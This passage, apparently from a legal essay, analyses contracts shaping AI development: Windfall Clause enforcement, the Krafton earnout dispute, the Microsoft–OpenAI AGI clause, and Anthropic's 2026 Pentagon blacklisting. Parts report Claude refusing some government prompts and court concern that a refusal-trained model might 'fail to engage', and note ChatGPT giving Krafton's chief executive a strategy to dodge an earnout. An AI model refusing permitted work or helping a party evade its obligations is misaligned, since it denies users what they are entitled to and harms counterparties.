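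This overlooks the effect of the bands. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a developer with no other profit sells its technology for $1 trillion, because buyers see only a small chance of a windfall. Nearly all of the price falls in the 1 per cent band, so the developer owes $8.8 billion. If the technology then earns the buyer $3 trillion a year, the distributor loses about $371 billion a year.

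*New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause* opened a series by Bridge on the EA Forum, a website of the effective altruism movement, meant to test the clause in seven common-law jurisdictions. Bridge was a law student at the time and shelved the project in 2023. A commenter on the first post described a subtler sale. A shareholder privately believes that one business unit will produce a windfall, and pushes the developer to exchange that unit for shares in an outside company. The developer then hands those shares to its own shareholders, who collect the windfall without the developer ever earning it.

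The distributor could sue, but Bridge's *England & Wales & Windfalls* concludes that an English court would often give it no adequate remedy. English damages cover losses that both sides, when they signed, could have expected as a not unlikely result of a breach. If the loss depends on what might have happened, the judge estimates the chance, so a 30 per cent chance of receiving $100 billion might be worth $30 billion. But the judge awards nothing for a merely speculative chance. The distributor would have to show that one business unit might soon earn over 1 per cent of world output, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

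A judge may refuse specific performance because the clause is a promise to pay money, for which damages may be adequate. If the distributor gave no consideration, a deed makes the promise binding in England but does not entitle the distributor to specific performance. A court will also not normally order the developer to break its contract with a buyer who acted in good faith, so a sale to such a buyer both breaches the developer's promise and removes the best remedy. The distributor could seek an injunction before the sale, but only if it heard about the sale in time, and a developer can transfer software rights instantly.

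American law implies a duty of good faith into contracts, and a sale designed to avoid the clause might breach it. English courts rarely imply such a duty. Some High Court judges have read express good-faith terms as requiring loyalty to the parties' common purpose, but the Court of Appeal has read one very narrowly. Bridge therefore recommends stating the contract's purpose at the start, adding both general and specific duties of good faith, and banning particular acts.

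One suggested term would make the developer give a day's notice before transferring technology in return for shares. This looks more useful than a broad duty of good faith, because the distributor would not need to prove a bad motive and could go to court before the buyer acquired any rights, though a week's notice would be better than a day's.

Some of these problems depend on the governing law and others on where the developer is based. The table gives Bridge's assessment for England.

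| Question | What usually determines the answer | Is it a problem in England? |
|---|---|---|
| Are there adequate remedies? | Governing law | Yes, and hard to fix |
| Is there a duty of good faith? | Governing law | Perhaps, and hard to fix |
| Is a promise without consideration binding? | Governing law | Only if the parties do not use a deed |
| May the directors sign? | Developer's home | No |
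| Can the developer issue new shares to the distributor? | Developer's home | Perhaps, if shareholders object |
| Does the clause breach competition law? | Developer's home | Unlikely, and easy to guard against |

London-based Google DeepMind could sign a contract under Delaware law to get better remedies, but English company law would still govern its directors' duties and its power to issue shares. Bridge advises English developers to look for a more suitable governing law, and foreign developers not to choose English law. Choosing another law may help with good faith and specific performance. It would help less with speculative losses, since other common-law countries calculate damages in much the same way.

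### When breaking the contract pays

A developer that cares only about money will break the contract if

p × A + C < W,

where W is the value of the payments it owes, p the probability that it loses in court, A the likely award and C its legal costs. The two cases below use invented figures, in billions of dollars.

| | Early sale of the technology | Refusal to pay after a windfall |
|---|---|---|
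| Value of payments owed (W) | 100 | 100 |
| Probability of losing (p) | 40 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Likely award (A) | 20 | 105, with interest |
| Legal costs (C) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected cost of breach | 8.5 | 100.25 |

The early sale saves the developer $91.5 billion on average. Even if the developer were certain to lose in court, it would pay only $20.5 billion, because the judge heavily discounts a windfall that has not happened yet. A developer that waits for the windfall and then refuses to pay gains nothing, because the profit is in its accounts, the formula gives the amount due, and the distributor can sue for it much as it would for an unpaid debt.

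The second result is fragile, however, because if good lawyers reduce the probability of losing to 90 per cent, the expected cost falls to $95 billion and breach becomes profitable again. The calculation also leaves out the reaction of angry employees, customers and governments, which could easily cost more than $5 billion. Only an extraordinary reaction would outweigh the gain from an early sale, so the most valuable repairs to the contract are those that prevent such a sale or make it expensive.

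### Possible repairs

The parties could let experts in AI and economics set the damages. English courts rarely overturn an expert determination, and a panel might take a future windfall more seriously than a judge would. If a panel raised the likely award for the early sale from $20 billion to $70 billion, and the probability of losing to 60 per cent, the expected cost of breach would be $42.5 billion, and the developer would still gain by breaching.

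The developer would also press for sceptics on the panel, and it would know more about its own technology than any panellist. For a contract across borders there is a further drawback. An expert's decision is not an arbitral award, so the distributor could not use the international rules for enforcing awards abroad. It would first need a judgment or an award based on the decision. (Experts can also decide whether a technical milestone has been reached, which is a different task from pricing a loss.)

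Another idea from the series is a clause in which both sides agree that a windfall is a realistic prospect. English courts sometimes hold parties to such statements, which would stop the developer from later arguing that the loss was speculative. According to the series, however, a court would more likely than not strike the clause down as a penalty, because it could bring huge damages to a distributor that had given little in return.

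That may be too pessimistic. The clause does not fix a sum, and English judges tend to respect terms that well-advised parties with similar bargaining power have negotiated. But a judge who accepts that a windfall was possible may still put its probability at 1 per cent.

It might be safer to avoid the penalty rule. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that the rule applies only to what a party must do *because* it has broken the contract. The contract could permit a sale of the technology on condition that the buyer signs the same clause, or that the developer pays the distributor a large share of the price. The payment would then be a condition of a permitted sale and would not arise from a breach. Courts look at substance as well as wording, so the drafters would have to make the permission genuine.

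The distributor could also take shares instead of cash. English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over shares if the claimant cannot buy them elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest non-voting shares or bonds that convert into shares when profits pass a threshold. By default, an English company needs a majority vote to issue new shares and a 75 per cent vote to set aside existing shareholders' right to buy them first. Winning these votes would be easy at a wholly owned subsidiary and difficult at a company with many reluctant investors.

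If the developer promises to issue shares only after a windfall, the distributor is exposed if the developer sells its technology first. A distributor that holds shares from the day of signing receives its portion of whatever the developer distributes to shareholders, including any shares in the company that bought the technology. It also has less need to sue, because the developer has already performed much of its promise.

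### What a Delaware court ordered in 2026

The series also recommended a term making specific performance the main remedy, but warned that English courts would probably not treat it as binding. A recent dispute about a video game suggests that Delaware courts give such terms more weight.

In 2021 the South Korean company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio that made the game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough, an arrangement called an earnout. According to the court's opinion, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), Krafton also promised to leave operational control with the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, and to dismiss them only for cause.

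By 2025 a sequel was nearly ready. According to *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, a note on the case by the law firm Sidley, Krafton projected an earnout of $191.8 million for a studio it valued at about $93.5 million. Its chief executive asked ChatGPT for a way out and received a strategy, along with a warning that the earnout would be hard to cancel. Krafton then dismissed all three leaders and blocked the studio from releasing the game.

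On 16 March 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery found that Krafton had invented its reasons for the dismissals. It reinstated Gill with control over the game's release and left any damages for a later stage. It also extended the earnout period by the length of Gill's absence, which Troutman's *Time Back on the Clock* (2026) gives as 258 days. Krafton objected that the order would cause friction. PC Gamer's *In a wild turn for the Subnautica 2 lawsuit* reported that the judge accepted there was "obvious bad blood" but said this did not excuse a material breach.

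It helped that the contract provided for specific performance. Sidley explains that a claimant normally needs clear and convincing grounds for this remedy, but that Delaware courts will enforce a term providing for it unless the party in breach gives a persuasive reason not to. But the court did not restore the founders to their posts, and it left Krafton free to choose the studio's directors as long as they did not interfere with Gill's control.

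The case is encouraging for the Windfall Clause where a developer sabotages its own profits or shuts out the people entitled to run a project. It is a weaker guide to an early sale, because Krafton still owned the studio and the judge could restore Gill without taking anything from an innocent buyer. Although the breach was obvious from the first day, the ruling came more than eight months after the dismissals. A court can make up for that delay by adding 258 days to an earnout period, but it has no way to recall an AI model that people copied in the meantime.

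The parties settled on 1 July 2026. Gill stepped down again and the developers received larger bonuses, according to Wilson's *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*. GamingBolt's *Subnautica 2 Studio CEO Departs Again* put the payout at more than $250 million. Krafton had broken its contract to avoid paying a projected $191.8 million, so the breach was a poor bargain, although the game's success also affected the final sum. The game had sold four million copies in early access, according to Parreno's (2026) *Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated*.

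### What became of the proposal

By late 2025 no frontier developer had publicly signed a Windfall Clause. Its proposers wrote that they were "not very confident", all things considered, that anyone should sign one.

OpenAI came closest to such a clause in practice. It capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, a rule O'Keefe and colleagues cited as similar to the clause. OpenAI dropped its profit caps when it restructured in October 2025, but gave its non-profit foundation a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. This right resembles a share-based clause, but the foundation also controls the company, so it is not an independent party with a reason to sue. A separate non-profit, the Windfall Trust, studies broader ways to spread wealth from AI and shares its name with one of the distribution schemes in the 2020 report.

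### From sharing profits to keeping a safety promise

A distributor under the Windfall Clause can at least say how much money it has lost. If the same charity instead held a developer's promise not to release a model before an outside test, it would have almost no loss to prove, like the cloud company in the earlier example. A in the formula above would then be close to zero.

However, the absence of a loss can help the charity obtain an order. In *Beswick v Beswick* (1967), a coal merchant transferred his business to his nephew, who promised to pay the merchant's widow £5 a week after the merchant died. The nephew stopped paying. The widow could not sue in her own right because she was not a party to the contract, so she sued on behalf of her husband's estate, which had lost nothing. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, ordered the nephew to pay her because token damages would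 have been unjust.

A charity could likewise argue that money is no substitute for a safety test. The charity should give consideration for the promise, and its contract would need the same flat ban on release and right to notice as the cloud company's. Under Delaware law, the contract should also provide for specific performance, as Krafton's did. The charity would still need a temporary injunction, because a judgment eight months later would be useless.

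Another danger is that a charity could release a developer from its safety promise in return for a large donation. The Krafton settlement involved a similar trade, though it was a reasonable way to end a commercial dispute. Gill gave up control of the studio as part of a deal over money, less than four months after winning it back.

To stop a charity's managers from misusing windfall money, O'Keefe and colleagues propose a safeguard from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne. The charity's charter can require it to give an outsider, called a contract plaintiff, the right to monitor the managers and sue them if they neglect its purpose. The same right would let the outsider challenge a charity that sold its consent to an untested release. The charter could also ban the charity from accepting any money from the developer.

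## The Microsoft–OpenAI clause on artificial general intelligence

A contract can make legal rights depend on how capable an AI system becomes. The best-known example is the AGI clause in the agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft, which has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. The original clause limited Microsoft's licence to technology that fell short of AGI. The companies rewrote it more than once and, by most accounts, ended it in April 2026.

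### The 2019 licence

In July 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft would also be the preferred partner for selling some of OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies", according to the announcement as quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology, and that the licences were meant to pay for building AGI.

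The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is almost word for word the definition in OpenAI's Charter. The definition works well enough as a mission statement, but in a contract, lawyers could dispute whether "most" work means most jobs, most tasks or most wages, whether manual work counts, and whether the humans in the comparison are average workers or experts.

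In 2023, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI stated that the six members of its non-profit board would decide when it had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. Microsoft had no seat on that board. Ticong (2025) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* that Microsoft could have kept using existing models after the board declared AGI, but risked losing all later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own, so Microsoft could not easily have prepared a replacement.

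A premature declaration would have been risky for OpenAI too. American courts generally expect a party with this kind of discretion to use it in good faith, so Microsoft could have sued. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for nearly all its computing power at the time.

### The $100 billion test of 2023

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement, citing documents OpenAI had given investors. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this requirement as an addition to the old definition, so a system would have to outperform humans and also be able to generate those profits.

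The $100 billion profit test keeps much of the vagueness of the Charter's wording because it depends on the systems' "ability" to earn that profit, which someone has to forecast, rather than on profit already earned, which accountants can check. Still, the test made an early declaration much harder to defend, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

Evidence from Musk's trial suggests that the figure came from Microsoft's target return. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that set this target at $92 billion, rising by 20 per cent a year from 2025. If the AGI test followed the target, four increases would have taken it to about $191 billion. The test would then have become harder to meet each year for reasons unrelated to technology. No public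 document confirms that the two figures moved together.

Accounts also conflict on what a declaration of AGI would have done after 2023. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. Musk's lawyer likewise said at trial that the 2023 agreement extended Microsoft's access to AGI. But GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, reported that until the companies changed the terms in 2025, a declaration by OpenAI's board would still have cut Microsoft off from future models. The companies did not announce the AGI terms of the 2023 agreement, and the press accounts alone cannot settle the point.

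### The expert panel of October 2025

By mid-2025 Microsoft and OpenAI openly disagreed over the clause. OODA Loop, summarising another outlet's report, wrote that OpenAI executives, including chief executive Sam Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, and Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause.

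Microsoft could block major changes to OpenAI's structure. According to GeekWire, such changes needed the approval of investors holding a majority of the contributed capital, and Microsoft had put in 85 per cent under the 2019 agreement. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and a large investment led by SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore needed Microsoft's consent by then, and Microsoft wanted protection from an AGI declaration it could not control.

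Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to new terms on 28 October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement did not define those guardrails. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

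A declaration could no longer take away Microsoft's products, but a lot of money still depended on it. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* gives the rate as roughly 20 per cent. OpenAI's revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025, so the share was worth about $4 billion a year and was growing. Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, also lasted until AGI. OpenAI would therefore benefit if the panel verified AGI quickly, while Microsoft would benefit from a delay.

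Transformer noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would apply. The Decoder argued that the companies with the most at stake were still making the decision. That criticism may be too harsh, since nobody had yet seen the panel at work, but the panel's independence would depend on who appointed its members, which the companies did not disclose.

### The end of the clause in 2026

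On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement the same day that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed (OpenAI, 2026).

The assurance lasted exactly two months. The analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* summarises a report by The Information that Microsoft feared selling OpenAI's products through Amazon would breach its own contract with OpenAI. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the solution themselves.

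Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. GeekWire, citing The Information, puts the cap at $38 billion. At a rate of 20 per cent, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of revenue.

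The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and Directions on Microsoft both infer from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applies. They must be right about the revenue share, but the companies did not say whether Microsoft's rights to research still end early if the panel verifies AGI, so part of the clause may remain in the unpublished text.

| Terms | Who decided whether AGI existed | What the decision would end | What is public |
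|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's access to later technology | The contract, since the 2026 trial |
| 2023 | OpenAI's board, with a test of about $100 billion in profits | Accounts conflict | The profit test only from press reports |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Revenue share, API exclusivity and research rights | A summary of the terms, but not the panel's rules |
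| April 2026 | Perhaps nobody | Possibly research rights | A summary of the terms; the cap's size only from press reports |

### Why the parties preferred dates

The clause's vague trigger made its value hard to estimate. Microsoft could not tell investors how long its access would last, and OpenAI could not be sure that a declaration would survive a lawsuit. Each could also use the uncertainty as a threat, so the clause was worth trading when either company needed something else. OpenAI gave up part of it in 2025, when it needed consent to restructure, and most of the rest in 2026, when it wanted to sell through Amazon.

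Both times the companies replaced a test of capability with a date. Both sides of a commercial partnership can plan around 2030 or 2032, but a date is little use in a safety commitment, because a model may become dangerous long before or long after it. A safety contract needs a capability trigger, so its drafters have to write a better test than the ones the companies replaced.

Profit would be a poor measure of danger, because a model could help someone build a weapon without earning its developer anything. Computing power is easier to measure. Another term of the October 2025 deal used it to limit the size of any AGI models that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared. Such a limit applies without a declaration. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power, so a fixed limit gradually allows more capable models. A named test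 with a passing score would measure the danger more directly, provided that the parties can replace the test when it becomes outdated and the developer cannot train its models to fail it.

An expert panel could decide cases that a score does not settle. The October 2025 arrangement would need one major change, because under its published terms the panel verified a declaration by OpenAI. This suited a dispute about revenue, in which OpenAI wanted AGI declared. But a developer that would have to halt a release if its model proved too capable has a strong incentive not to make the declaration. The other party or an outsider should therefore be able to refer the question to the panel.

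The contract should also block the release while the panel deliberates, so that the developer gains nothing by delay. It would have to give the panel access to the unreleased model, set a deadline, and name an outside body to appoint members if the parties cannot agree. English courts rarely overturn an expert determination (see the Windfall Clause section).

### Google's agreement with DeepMind

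Google and the London AI company DeepMind may have made a similar agreement five years before OpenAI's. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the press reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's sister magazine, 1843, that the companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the purchase. The agreement reportedly put any AGI that DeepMind created under the board's control.

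On paper this went further than Microsoft's clause, which governed who could use and sell the technology. However, Hodson relied on unnamed sources, and neither company has published the agreement. Outsiders do not know how it defined AGI, who could enforce it or whether it is still in force.

In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy, including a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year, and DeepMind remained its subsidiary. The newspaper relied largely on people familiar with the negotiations, so its account of each side's motives is less certain than the outcome.

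Google's purchase of DeepMind would have weakened the agreement, because a parent company can normally replace the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary, and the new directors can agree to cancel a contract between the two. DeepMind could have resisted cancellation only if someone outside Google's control, such as the founders personally or an independent trustee, also had enforceable rights.

### Cancellation by consent

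OpenAI and Microsoft were just as free to cancel their clause, although neither owned the other outright. People outside a contract may have benefited from it for years, but they can object to its cancellation only if they have rights under it or another law lets them.

Making outsiders third-party beneficiaries helps only if their rights become fixed. In England, an outsider can fix its rights by relying on the term, as in the hospital example, unless the contract provides otherwise. It can also fix them by telling the promisor that it accepts the term. Similarly, under the American Restatement, the parties can no longer freely change the term once the beneficiary has justifiably relied on it, sued to enforce it, or accepted it at a party's request.

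Secrecy makes these protections nearly useless, because people cannot accept or rely on a term they have never seen. The exact wording of the 2019 clause became public at about the time the companies abandoned it. A safety contract should therefore be public, at least in the parts that protect outsiders, and a named charity or public body should accept its rights in writing on the day of signing. Better still, that body could be a full party to the contract, so that any amendment would need its signature.

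The AGI clause was largely a commercial term, so its removal is arguably weak evidence about how a clause drafted for safety would fare. It allocated licences and revenue, and did not require OpenAI to test a model or delay its release. Had the board declared AGI, OpenAI could have sold the system itself the next day. In 2019, Brockman also explained the licences mainly as a way to raise money. But OpenAI presented the board's power as part of its non-profit mission, and the clause would have kept OpenAI's most powerful technology out of a large company's hands.

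The commercial nature of the clause helps explain why the companies dropped it, but they would have had the same power to cancel a promise to test every model. They might have hesitated for fear of bad publicity or because a regulator was watching. However, OpenAI had a reason to keep the AGI clause until Microsoft offered something in return, whereas a developer would usually be glad to lose a costly testing duty. A partner that sells the developer's models would also profit from their earlier release.

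## The Pentagon contracts of Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers also use contracts to restrict their customers. Anyone who buys access to a model accepts a usage policy (or acceptable-use policy), which lists forbidden uses such as making weapons or stalking people. This agreement meets the requirement of consideration, because the customer gets access to the model in return for its money and promises. If the customer builds the model into its own product, the developer must require it to impose the same limits on its users, who otherwise have no contract with the developer.

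A developer rarely needs a court to enforce such terms. It can close a customer's account within minutes when the model runs on servers the developer controls. It can also train the model to refuse forbidden requests, which prevents some breaches. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested how well these methods work when the customer is a state.

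### What Anthropic sold to the department

In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model Claude for national-security work, through other companies' platforms. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and eventually allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at first. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

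The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calls the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means, see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a deployed model. If the department had broken the policy, Anthropic would probably not have known, and the model would have kept working. Anthropic's main sanction was to refuse to supply the next version.

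A lawsuit would have been little help to Anthropic. In contract claims against the federal government, American courts generally award money rather than order performance, and Anthropic could hardly have calculated its damages from the surveillance of other people. Where it supplied Claude through the department's contractors, the privity rule would ordinarily also have barred a claim against the government.

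### How a contract term led to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to direct weapons by itself, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

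Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government can use to keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems. The department might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

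Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations, dated 3 March, rested on two statutes. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei a draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here."

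Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). If so, insisting on the two limits cost it far more than the $200 million agreement was worth.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under the newer statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Rita Lin heard the challenge under the older statute in San Francisco, and the two courts reached opposite results.

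| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
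| Why the department acted | Largely to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was a hearing necessary first? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin decided the case by summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the parties do not dispute the important facts. She read § 3252 as a law against covert acts and hacking. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and she found no reason to think it would move from hard bargaining to sabotage. The government first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but later dropped that claim and said it could not trust the company's future models. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

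The department also used a risk assessment by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, although its own rules called for one by the under secretary for intelligence. It told Congress that no milder measure would be enough, but it didn't discuss any. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. This supported Lin's finding that the government had retaliated against speech protected by the First Amendment. The government conceded that Hegseth had no power to ban military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Mondaq notes that the company lost on one claim, that Trump had exceeded the president's own powers.

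The statute in the Washington case has broader wording. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, gave "manipulate" its dictionary meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but it read the statute as depending on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

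Katsas was particularly concerned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as writing that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". The opinion relied on tasks that Claude had refused for government users and on a dispute over its use in an overseas operation. The government had abandoned its claim about interference after deployment, but it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

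Lin's findings seem to weaken this evidence. She described a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, but the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked another contractor about Claude's role in the overseas operation, and Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection. Lin also found that the department and its contractors test every new model before approving it. Such tests might still miss a rare refusal, so the military's worry had some basis, but it applies to any developer's model.

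The two rulings are compatible as readings of different statutes. The majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but held that § 4713 did not require one. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the facts. Lin viewed the government as punishing a critic, whereas the majority pointed out that the department had tolerated Anthropic's safety advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published essays on AI and war.

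### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third member of the panel, thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. The word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read a general term at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the specific ones before it. She concluded that Congress had meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that the majority's reading means a contractor must accept the secretary's terms or risk being designated a threat to national security.

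The ruling could affect companies well beyond AI. National Law Review gives the example of an online software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bill. The majority took "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow something, so the government could call that ordinary power a supply-chain risk. No court has yet decided such a case, and the statute also requires the secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security. But the majority deferred to Hegseth on that point too, letting him make a "clean break" because reviewing Claude system by system would have been slow and expensive.

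On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the majority had turned a statute about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse predicted that day that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

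The § 4713 designation remains in force until the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes. Lin's permanent injunction protects Anthropic from the § 3252 designation and the wider bans, but contractors still cannot use Claude in their work for the department. They may use it in unrelated business, though National Law Review expects some to drop it entirely because the boundary is unclear.

The two courts also differed on temporary relief. Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, less than a month after the ban. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court said Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" and did not want judges to manage military purchasing during an active conflict.

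### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The wording OpenAI published lets the department use its AI "for all lawful purposes", but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also cites a department directive dated 25 January 2023, which requires the military to test autonomous weapons rigorously before deploying them.

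OpenAI said the contract referred to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at the time, so the department would have to meet those standards even if it later relaxed them. When a user on X asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of use, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national-security partnerships, replied that the company had intended it to mean the law at signing.

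The difference could be large. Suppose that when the parties sign, department policy requires an officer to approve each strike, and that the department abolishes the rule two years later. On OpenAI's reading, an officer must still approve any strike that uses its model. On the other reading, the contract no longer requires human control, because no policy does.

*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026), published by the AI research company Answer.AI, concluded that OpenAI was wrong. It argues that "lawful" normally means lawful when someone acts, and that the restriction on weapons only repeats what the law and department policy already require. A party that wants to fix the law at the date of signing can use a freezing clause, an express term found mainly in international investment agreements, but the published contract text contains none. Charlie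 Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, observed that the department can change its own policies "whenever it wants".

Their reading of the words is convincing, but one of their main precedents does not quite fit. In 1871 a railway gave an injured couple, the Mottleys, free travel for life. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court refused to make the railway honour its promise. The case shows that a new prohibition overrides an old contract. OpenAI worries instead that the law will become more permissive. The department could then obey both the new law and a stricter contract, just as a tenant can promise not to smoke in a flat where smoking is legal.

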